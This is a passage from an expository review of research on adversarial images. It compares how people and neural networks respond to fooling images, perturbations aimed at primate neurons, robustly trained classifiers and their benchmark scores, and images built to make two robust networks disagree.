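of them as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half the pictures or more. The average was just under five out of 48.

Firestone reviewed the Bristol paper for the journal eLife, which published the signed review with replies from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone defended the original count by comparing it to a test of the claim that a diet is totally ineffective. A researcher can measure the average weight loss or count how many dieters lost any weight. If 95% lost some, the claim is wrong, even if most of them lost only a pound. Firestone also noted that the blindfold score is 45%, not the 50% a reader might assume, which makes 88% more impressive.

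Both points are correct, but they concern only whether there is any agreement at all. The average is the better measure of how often a person will guess a machine's label. The blog post's stricter count doesn't give that average either, because it includes only people whose own scores were reliably above chance. They made up 81% of people in the first experiment and 31% in the test of first against second choice. In that second test, a person needed 32 matches out of 48 to pass and the average was just under 30, so many people who were slightly but truly better than chance would have failed. Fewer than two in 100 people would pass by luck alone.

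People's agreement with the network also varied widely between pictures. In the tests with 48 labels, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 collages, while a few, such as "chainlink fence", plainly looked like the thing named. The network's label was usually not people's first choice, but it ranked ninth or tenth on average, compared with about 24th for a label picked at random. People could evidently rule out many labels even when they didn't choose the network's.

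### How the wrong answers change the score

How often people guess the network's label depends on which other labels they can choose from. Suppose a picture contains only yellow and black stripes and a network labels it "wasp". People rule out any label that doesn't fit the stripes and guess among the rest. With four labels, chance is always 25%, but people will pick "wasp" more often when fewer of the other labels fit.

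| Labels offered | Labels that fit the stripes | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| wasp, teapot, violin, igloo | 1 | 100% |
| wasp, tiger, violin, igloo | 2 | 50% |
| wasp, tiger, barrier tape, rugby shirt | 4 | 25% |

The picture, the network and the people's eyesight are the same in every row. If everyone thought the stripes looked most like barrier tape, agreement in the last row would be zero.

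In the first Bristol experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the 48 collages, each with the network's label and three alternatives. For 100 people, the alternatives were drawn at random from the original list. For another 100, the researchers chose alternatives that shared some visible feature with the picture. One collage, which the network called a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with the competing ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from a list that included all these competitors.

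Firestone objects in a review that this is close to "double-dipping", because the researchers chose labels that they thought suited the pictures, then found that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues accepted the danger and replied that they do not claim agreement would be near chance if people could see all 1,000 labels. The objection rules out treating 28.5% as typical. The narrower result still holds, because finding other labels that people like as much as the network's is enough to show that the picture doesn't point them to one label.

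The second experiment used different pictures and drew the wrong labels at random. The 2015 program had produced five collages for each label, all of which the network classified with equal confidence. In the first version of the paper, the researchers chose the collages that looked most and least like the label. After the reviewers questioned this, they had 100 people choose and then tested 200 others. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the "most like" collages and below chance for the "least like" ones. People's answers matched the network's label for one "tile roof" collage 75% of the time in the first experiment, but for a different "tile roof" collage they matched about 17% of the time.

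This counts against the idea that people and networks share a notion of what a tile roof looks like. It counts less against Zhou and Firestone's claim about a typical fooling image, because they used the examples that Nguyen and colleagues displayed and did not search for easy ones. They also predicted that the method would produce a mixture. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, an earlier conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), shows a wide mixture, with agreement on ten collages ranging from 5% to 59% when people had ten labels to choose from.

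### Pictures on which people do no better than chance

The third Bristol experiment compared collages and static made for two kinds of network, one trained on ImageNet photographs and one on handwritten digits. People choosing from ten labels agreed with the ImageNet network about 26% of the time. For the digit network, agreement was 13.5% on collages and 10.4% on static, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

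For the fourth experiment, the researchers made their own static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or another ImageNet network classified the image with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw five photographs of an object, such as a robin, and chose which of three static images contained one. They scored at chance overall, and did not score reliably above chance on any single image. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's static, scoring 29% where chance was 12.5%, perhaps because those images often have a faint object near the middle.

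In a review of the paper, Firestone calls the fourth experiment its most interesting part and accepts that people were at chance, but disagrees with Dujmović and colleagues about why. Zhou and Firestone had argued that some adversarial patterns are too fine for human eyes, in which case people's failure would be weak evidence about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that one method can produce both readable and unreadable collages, so sharpness of vision can't be the main explanation. They add that changes to an object's colour or pose, which people can see clearly, also mislead networks. Firestone agrees about the collages but maintains that eyesight could explain people's failure with the static. The experiment did not test this by showing the networks blurred pictures.

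The reviewers' more basic objection was that two networks might also disagree about each other's fooling images, in which case poor agreement with people would reveal nothing special about people. To address this, the researchers added a fifth experiment with 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. It also tested Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that visible patterns which fool many accurate systems tend to look like their targets to people. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly below chance when the wrong labels came from suggestions by 20 other people.

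The conjecture therefore holds if "look like" means "look more like the target than like some random object", but not if it means "look more like the target than like anything else". The experiment was a somewhat harder test of the conjecture than it might have been, because one of the researchers had first removed images that simply depicted the category, which people would have found easiest.

### What the two groups still dispute

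The dispute is partly about what the 2019 paper claimed. Firestone's review describes a modest goal of testing Nguyen and colleagues' phrase "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". The paper succeeded by that standard, and Nguyen told Firestone that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues respond that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that such images can be made, and had noted that some become recognisable once a person knows the label. Dujmović and colleagues also quote stronger language from the 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement". At the reviewers' request, they withdrew their description of the 2019 paper's statistics as "unsound".

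Researchers also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people and machines with similar underlying abilities can behave differently because they work under different constraints. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can normally say "that's just a pattern". Giving people a list removes this difference, but the Bristol experiments show that a short list introduces another, because the network picked its label from 1,000 candidates and the person from two or four. The evidence supports the claim that people can often tell which of two unrelated labels a network gave, but not that they see in the picture what the network responded to.

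### Mistakes on ordinary photographs

A later study from Firestone's group, *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023), used ordinary, unaltered photographs that consistently fool many different networks. A network might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. Researchers call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", although no one designed them to mislead.

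In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would get wrong. In the next three, they predicted what the wrong label would be, which takes more than noticing that a picture is unusual. In the fifth, participants could still anticipate mistakes when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how someone monitors a system.

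These results don't settle the dispute over fooling images, because a straw umbrella shares its material and colour with a broom. They are more relevant to everyday errors. But the photographs came from a collection chosen for being hard, so the difference between easy and hard pictures was probably clearer than it would be in a normal camera feed.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report from their earlier work that people tend to assume an AI system reaches decisions the way they do. Someone who assumes this will expect mistakes on pictures that look confusing and trust the system on pictures that look clear. This may be why people can predict the error on the bird and its shadow, but the assumption fails for the panda, which looks clear. Folke and colleagues found that maps of the image regions that influenced the label helped people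 catch errors, as did example pictures, but the benefits did not add up when both were shown.

### Which ability helps someone checking a machine

The word "decipher" can refer to three different abilities. One is being fooled, which means sincerely giving the machine's wrong answer, and a checker who is fooled will approve the error. Google's participants were very slightly biased toward the machine's wrong answer. The people who matched "bagel" to a golden blob were mostly not fooled, since they could see it looked like a bagel without believing it was one. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud.

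Of the three abilities, noticing that an image is odd is the most useful to someone checking a machine's labels, because they can then distrust the label even if they can't identify the object. The eight experiments of 2019 did not measure this ability, because participants knew that every picture had produced a surprising answer, whereas a checker has to find the few suspicious pictures among many normal ones. The first and last experiments by Nartker and colleagues come closer to measuring it. However, this ability doesn't help when a perturbation is too small to see.

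Predicting the label is less useful at that stage because the machine's answer is usually already on the screen. Seeing that answer first could even do harm if a pattern becomes more convincing once a person knows what it is supposed to be, though neither group tested this. Prediction is more useful before anyone relies on the system. A tester who can guess that a network will mistake a straw umbrella for a broom may also be able to guess which farm machinery it will mistake for a rocket launcher, and can then test the system on photographs of that machinery.

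## Images designed with models closer to the brain

Most of the perturbations in the experiments above affected people only weakly. This may be because human vision is robust, or because nobody has attacked it directly. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, raised the second possibility, that each brain has its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can compute gradients through it.

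Szegedy and colleagues' digit-reading test showed that a network can cope with heavy random noise and still fail under a much weaker attack. The same may be true of people, but researchers have mostly tested them with noise, blur and perturbations computed on ordinary networks. Perturbations computed on one network often fail to fool another, so their failure to fool a person is weak evidence that the person is robust.

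The argument that human vision has hidden weaknesses is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed attack on a poor model of the brain. But if it is correct, images designed with models closer to the brain should have stronger effects for changes of the same size. Several experiments since 2020 have tested this on monkeys and people.

These experiments measure size in different ways. Most limit the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a standard colour picture with 150,528 values, this converts to a root-mean-square (RMS) change in the usual levels from 0 to 255:

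RMS change = 255 × L2 / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 × L2.

If every value changes by 5 levels, the RMS change is 5. The RMS change can never exceed ε, the limit on how much each value can change, so the two measures are easy to compare.

### Attacks on monkey neurons

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues placed electrodes in the face patches of two macaques. Neurons in these patches respond mainly to faces. The patches are in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The researchers fitted a network to the responses of 22 of these neurons and used it as a stand-in for the monkey's visual system. The network explained about 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to new pictures.

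The researchers altered human faces towards monkey faces, monkey faces towards human faces, and noise patterns towards human faces, with RMS changes of 14 to 28 levels. For comparison, they blended in real faces from the target category and computed perturbations on 14 ordinary networks. People saw the pictures for at least a second, without a visual mask, and chose between two categories.

At the largest size, people chose "monkey" for 64% of the human faces altered with the neuron-fitted model, compared with at most 14% for blur, noise and scrambling of the same size. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks had little effect on people or on the monkeys' neurons. These results fit the prediction, but in the other two directions blending in a real face worked best, succeeding 77% and 94% of the time. The neuron-fitted model's alterations also affected neurons less than people. A program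 that read the monkeys' neural responses classified only 19% of the same kind of altered human faces as monkeys.

Yuan and colleagues estimated how large a change to the pixels must be for half of the attacks to succeed. For people, it was about 27 pixel levels from human to monkey and 23 from monkey to human, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 for the 14 ordinary networks. People therefore tolerated changes 11 to 19 times as large. The researchers describe the gap as more than a hundredfold because they compared squared changes. Both figures probably exaggerate the difference, as the researchers acknowledge for their own, because they could optimise the images much more easily for the networks.

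The order reversed for noise patterns turned into faces. People needed changes of only about 8 levels, an estimate extrapolated below the sizes tested, while the networks needed 73. The networks had the harder task, because they had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other categories, while people chose between two buttons and had instructions that mentioned faces. People also readily see faces in things that aren't faces. Still, the result shows that human vision is not more robust than a network's to every kind of image change.

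Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to a direct attack by repeatedly correcting their model. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, each covering a small group of neurons. They showed the monkey perturbed pictures, compared its responses with the model's predictions, refitted the model and made new perturbations for the next day. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of their smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold with no increase in perturbation size. This is the clearest support for the idea that researchers can use a better model to find weaknesses they would miss with a worse one.

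For each site, they measured

sensitivity = average over photographs of (largest |r(x + δ) − r(x)|) / σ,

where r(x) is the response to photograph x, δ is a perturbation within the size limit, and σ is the usual spread of the site's responses to different photographs. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust classifiers. The monkey's true sensitivity can only be higher, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the monkey.

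Most sites responded strongly to some categories and weakly to others. Guo and colleagues used RMS changes averaging 2.6 levels to make sites respond as strongly to pictures from their least preferred category as to pictures from their favourite. At 6.6 levels, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories. The neurons still reacted to the smallest change tested, 0.7 levels, but people who compared the altered and original pictures were right only 51% of the time about whether they differed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

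The researchers call this a paradox because vision seems stable even though the neurons behind it are easy to disturb. They suggest that object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors, either by combining signals from many neurons or in a later area.

Later recordings are relevant to the second explanation. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of chosen sites in three macaques, while leaving neighbouring sites alone, by altering the images the animals saw. They typically recorded from about ten sites at a time. The intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations over four experiments and was roughly two and a half times as large as the side effects. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations.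 One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. The method worked about as well when pictures appeared in a sequence that imitated a moving gaze. But the model overestimated the effects, and it predicted that no single fixed pattern would work on every picture.

The researchers describe these changes as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and did not test what people or monkeys perceived. They also limited the side effects on other neurons rather than the change in pixels, so their result can't be placed at a fixed point on the RMS scale. The researchers suggest that if the changes really are almost invisible, many different patterns of activity in this area must lead to nearly the same perception. That would fit the idea that the brain corrects such errors. Disturbing ten sites may also be too little to change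 what an animal sees, because the inferior temporal cortex has about 10 million neurons.

### Changing what people report seeing

The 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues bears on the first explanation, that recognition is less robust than it seems. Its strong effects came from perturbations computed on robust classifiers, whose internal responses match those of the primate brain better than an ordinary network's do. At an RMS change of 20 levels, people failed to choose the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among the nine animals. These figures are corrected for occasional random clicks.

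The size of the change alone can't explain this, because perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network failed, and so did blending in a randomly chosen photograph of the target animal. The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the training set. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting picture was an arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media, and 70% when it was pure noise, although some of the pictures that started as noise were unconvincing.

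To compare people with a network fairly, the researchers also tested the perturbations on a second robust classifier with the same design but separate training. They made the images without access to the gradients of either the second classifier or the people. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the second classifier did to be disrupted equally. This gap is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found between people and ordinary networks, though the tasks differed.

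The experiment therefore supports part of Kriegeskorte's argument, since using a better model revealed large effects that had not been found with ordinary networks. It did not test whether each brain has individual weaknesses, because the researchers pooled answers from different people, sometimes only two for one picture, and designed no perturbation for a particular person. They leave open how many of these effects are common to everyone. The monkey experiments did target individual animals, but they measured the responses of neurons rather than what the animals saw.

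These images could succeed even if the categories used by people and robust classifiers only partly overlapped, so their success doesn't show that the categories are the same. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, where people and robust classifiers still disagreed on many images.

### Why robust classifiers produce meaningful changes

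A perturbation computed on an ordinary network usually looks like faint static, while one computed on a robust classifier often resembles part of the target object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this difference to the kinds of features each network uses. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks.

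Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f, scaled to have an average of zero, is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation δ within the size limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose two features both score 0.5 on the first measure. The worst perturbation lowers the first feature's score by 0.1, to 0.4, so that feature is robust. The second feature's score falls by 1, to −0.5, so that feature now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both because both improve accuracy on unaltered pictures.

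Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They perturbed each training picture towards another class and labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog with an almost invisible perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

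| Training pictures | Accuracy on ten classes of small pictures (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with the same new label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call real dogs cats and score badly. The networks still did far better than guessing, so they must have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations look like static to a person, but they evidently contain patterns that help identify real photographs.

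Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The gradient search therefore has to alter robust features to change a robust classifier's output, and people rely on many of the same features. This would explain why the resulting changes look meaningful and affect people. The changes also have to be larger because robust features are, by definition, hard to change.

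The explanation based on non-robust features is incomplete. Its originators accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of model parameters and don't use non-robust features directly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

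*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are tied to things people can see, such as a small but telling part of a dog's nose. If so, even a perturbation from an ordinary network might contain faint traces of the target that people can detect. That could help explain why Google's participants leaned towards the target 52% of the time at ε = 2, though nobody has tested the connection.

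### Robust and ordinary models of the human brain

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) looked for the same contrast in models of the human brain. Using existing scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs, they trained models to predict activity in the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Models built on ordinary networks predicted this activity about as accurately as models built on robust classifiers.

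Image perturbations with an RMS change of about 3 levels, too small for people to detect in a pilot test, greatly altered the predictions of the models built on ordinary networks. Randomised noise of the same size had hardly any effect, and a perturbation that worked on one of these models did little to the others. These models are all supposed to describe the same brain areas, so they can't all be right about which small changes matter.

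The models built on robust classifiers required larger perturbations, but these transferred better and looked meaningful. The search changed the predicted activity of the face area by making pictures look more or less like faces, and raised the prediction for the scene area by turning people into background. McNeal and Ratan Murty made no new scans, so the effect of these images on the brain is still only a prediction.

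Researchers have also taken the opposite approach, making a network more like the brain and then attacking it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to match recorded activity in seven human visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to earlier ones, and matching to shuffled brain data did not produce the same benefit. The visual cortex therefore seems to represent pictures in a way that protects against attacks that defeat ordinary networks. Greater reliance on coarse detail explained little of this protection. The result doesn't rule out weaknesses to other attacks.

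### When the picture itself has changed

A perturbation fools someone only if the picture still shows what it showed before. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a small change can replace the object in a picture. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an RMS change of 12 levels, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using 14. Someone who calls the first altered picture a pineapple is correct. The table puts these pictures on the same scale as the experiments.

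| Case | RMS change, in levels out of 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Panda photograph, ordinary network | 1 at most | Network answers "gibbon" |
| Altered faces, 14 ordinary networks (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.1 | Half of the attacks succeed |
| Google's side-by-side pictures at ε = 2, people | 2 at most | 52% choose the target |
| Single sites in a macaque (Guo and colleagues) | 2.6 | Least preferred category excites a site as much as its favourite |
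| Pineapple and strawberry (Tramèr and colleagues) | 12 and 14 | A different object is in the picture |
| Robust classifiers' perturbations, people (Gaziv and colleagues) | 20 | About 60% choose the target |
| Altered human and monkey faces, people (Yuan and colleagues) | 23 to 27 | Half of the attacks succeed |
| Google's 63-millisecond pictures, people | 32 at most | A few more errors per 100 pictures |
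| Two typical ImageNet photographs (Gaziv and colleagues) | 85 | Unrelated pictures |

Every large effect on people in the table required a bigger change than the pineapple did. In 2022, Guo and colleagues objected to the size of the changes in the Google study of 2018 and the work on face cells. They wrote that above an L2 distance of 20, or 13 levels, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in another object, without a model of the brain. The same laboratory's 2023 experiment used an L2 distance of 30 for its main results.

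Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because random noise of that size does not change what people see, and they note that it is far below the distance between two typical photographs. Neither fact shows that the picture still depicts the original animal. Random noise spreads its change over the whole picture, while an aimed perturbation can concentrate it in a few important places, as someone drawing a beak would. The failure of simple blending does show that the robust classifier used its limited change efficiently, but an efficient change can still draw a new animal into the picture.

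No single size limit can solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives a picture x a new true class as

ε*(x) = min { size of Δ : people give x + Δ a different valid label },

and this differs from picture to picture. They also prove that a measure of distance which always matched human judgment would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could label any new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, and it would always be right.

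An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the limit on how much each pixel may change can be set too high. Researchers altered 100 digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 40% of its range, and most people agreed on a new label for 88 of them. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of digits under any change within that limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it kept giving the old answer after the digit had become a different one.

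Longer viewing can help test whether an altered picture shows something new or people are misreading it. If people correct themselves when they look longer, they at first misread a picture that still showed the original object. The effects in the 2023 experiment barely depended on viewing time, which fits a changed picture better than a passing illusion. But even the longest view lasted less than a second, so the experiment did not test what people see when they inspect the images at leisure. The large effects therefore show that a robust classifier can redraw a picture with small changes in a way that people understand. They are weaker evidence that people misread pictures that still show the original object.

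The distinction matters less to someone who uses a picture to learn what was in front of a camera. If an attacker turns a photograph of a truck into a convincing picture of an ambulance, the viewer will be wrong about the scene even though their eyesight is working normally. This is forgery, and a careful look may not reveal it. But the attacker must alter the image file, so the viewer can guard against it by checking where the file came from or comparing it with another camera's view.

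## Robust classifiers compared with people in 2026

Engineers built robust classifiers to resist small perturbations, but the classifiers are also good tools for altering what people see. They have narrowed the gap between networks and people but haven't closed it. At a perturbation size that hardly affects people, a top-ranked network still misclassifies more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Robust networks also agree with people less often than people agree with each other on strange images that weren't designed to fool the networks.

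### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. The goal is to find network parameters θ that

minimise the average, over training pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where f_θ is the network, δ is the perturbation, and L is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The "max" stands for an attacker who does as much damage as the limit allows. The "minimise" stands for an engineer who prepares the network for that attacker.

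Finding the worst perturbation exactly is impractical, so the training program approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these steps with ε = 8:

1. Add a random change of at most 8 levels to every pixel value.
2. From there, run the usual gradient search for ten steps of 2 levels each, moving away from the correct label and staying within the limit.
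3. Adjust the network's parameters slightly so that it does better on the altered picture, while also rewarding accuracy on the unaltered one.

Each adjustment changes which perturbations work, so the program has to compute new attacks in every round. With ten attack steps, a round takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation by training mostly with a one-step attack on photographs shrunk to a quarter of their usual area, then briefly with a three-step attack on full-size photographs. This allowed them to train a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images.

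### How high the scores are

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly after an attack alters them. A weak attack makes any defence look good. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was set up because researchers could not tell which of the defences in more than 3,000 papers worked. It runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every network. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, since these sometimes succeed where AutoAttack fails.

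*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the top-ranked network in three tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

| Test | Top-ranked robust network, unaltered pictures | Same network under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
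| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |

The ImageNet leader is a modified version of Swin-L, an attention-based network. Another robust Swin-L correctly labelled 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 photographs before the attack and 62.3% after it.

These scores are still much better than those of a model with no defence. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting*, a 2026 paper on defending vision-language models, reports attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. At ε = 4, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0% on all eight image collections, including one on which it had scored 94% before the attack.

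The leaderboard is also somewhat out of date, because its newest network is from 2024. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% on ImageNet with their billion-parameter network, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5%. Both results are about nine points above the top network on the leaderboard.

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that they scored 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, on average, than ordinary networks of the same design. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary network.

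People have no score on the ImageNet test, but participants in Google's study made relatively few errors at ε = 16, four times the test's limit. However, the comparison favours people because AutoAttack has full access to the network it attacks.

Networks can gain some robustness without adversarial training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the way human eyesight matures by training networks on blurred, low-contrast pictures with little colour, which gradually became clearer. Accuracy under a strong multi-step attack rose from 11% to 39%, although the networks had never been trained on an adversarial example. The gradual increase in contrast helped most. Adversarially trained networks did well against similar attacks but worse on some kinds of random noise, and took 4.6 times as much computing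 time to train.

### When people make the same mistakes

Some of the errors counted against robust networks may be correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a small change can replace the object in a picture, and a benchmark that keeps the old label will then mark the right answer as wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.7%, mislabelling 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 pictures, and the three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, they would have scored 90.5% on the whole test.

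The researchers judged a picture valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer showed their original object clearly. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The limit on changes to the pictures was only ε = 8, but the attacks targeted a robust network, which tends to produce meaningful changes, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide.

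Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the people's to 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points with or without those pictures, so their bad labels lower both scores but don't explain why the network does worse than people.

The researchers also predicted that, with their methods, robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and training data grew. They estimated that matching people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This ceiling is very close to the human score, but that score comes from three researchers and assumes they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures.

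### Pictures that split two robust networks

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks put the boundaries between categories where people do. They looked for "controversial" images, which two networks confidently place in different categories. Anyone who chooses between those two categories must disagree with at least one of the networks.

In earlier work, researchers had made such images by changing pixels directly. When both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the result. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a program trained to generate pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs. It builds a picture from 128 numbers that determine its appearance and a setting for which classes to show. An evolutionary search varied these inputs, testing 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. If one network's target is "lion" and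 the other's is "race car", the search tries to

minimise −log P₁(lion | x) − log P₂(race car | x),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give picture x. This adds together the penalties of two ordinary targeted attacks, so the total is low only if both networks are confident.

The researchers used four robust networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two attention-based (ViT-B and Swin-L), which form six pairs. Eight categories, from indigo birds to garbage trucks, gave 56 ways to assign a different target to each network in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of pair and targets, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

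Sixty people in the United States each judged 168 of the pictures online with no time limit, and every picture received ten judgments. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two categories came from competing networks.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on pictures aimed at that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
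| Majority of the other nine people with a person, on the same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks with people, on pictures aimed at other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks with people, on all pictures (average) | 67.3% |
| One person with another, on all pictures (average) | 81.3% |

When all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, so confusing pictures do not explain the low scores in the first row. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48% to 53% of their answers, while the majority answer among the other people matched about 93%. A measure that also took confidence into account showed a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks and no reliable one for the other two.

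A network with human-like category boundaries would have scored well above 50%, even on pictures designed to make two networks disagree. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with enough random variation to make them as inconsistent as real people. That network agreed with the simulated people 85% to 88% of the time on pictures aimed at it.

The average of the four scores, however, had to be close to 50%. Each picture was designed to make two networks disagree, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and one network's score can rise only if another's falls. The first row shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it gives little evidence of how far they all are from people. The search's success is better evidence of a general gap. If both networks in a pair had shared people's categories,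 the search should not have found so many pictures that people sorted consistently and the two networks sorted differently.

The researchers did not use the 17 other networks to make or choose the pictures, so this constraint does not apply to them. On average, these networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, a little over halfway from guessing to the 81.3% agreement between two people. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't have a common way of classifying these pictures either. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not reliably agree more with people, although a comparison of 17 networks could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

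These results don't show that the networks failed at what they were trained to do, because adversarial training controls their answers only near real photographs, and the generated pictures can be far from any photograph. The researchers also note that they tested only networks designed for ImageNet and ε = 4, that the networks differed in how they were trained, and that only one trained copy of each was available. They therefore can't say whether a network's design caused its disagreements with people.

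The choices were also forced, so someone who chose "lion" may not have seen a lion. Because the researchers selected pictures on which robust networks disagreed, 67.3% is not an estimate of agreement on ordinary photographs.

### Networks that are too stable

A network can also ignore changes that matter to people. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same internal responses in a network as some natural picture, even if the two look nothing alike to a person. Reznik and colleagues report that in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, people could recognise a network's metamers in much the same cases as other networks could. Part of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits the 2026 result, in which networks agreed with people much more often on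 pictures aimed at other networks.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* turns the usual attack around. It looks for a picture x′ such that

the distance from x to x′ is greater than ε, and the network still gives the correct label.

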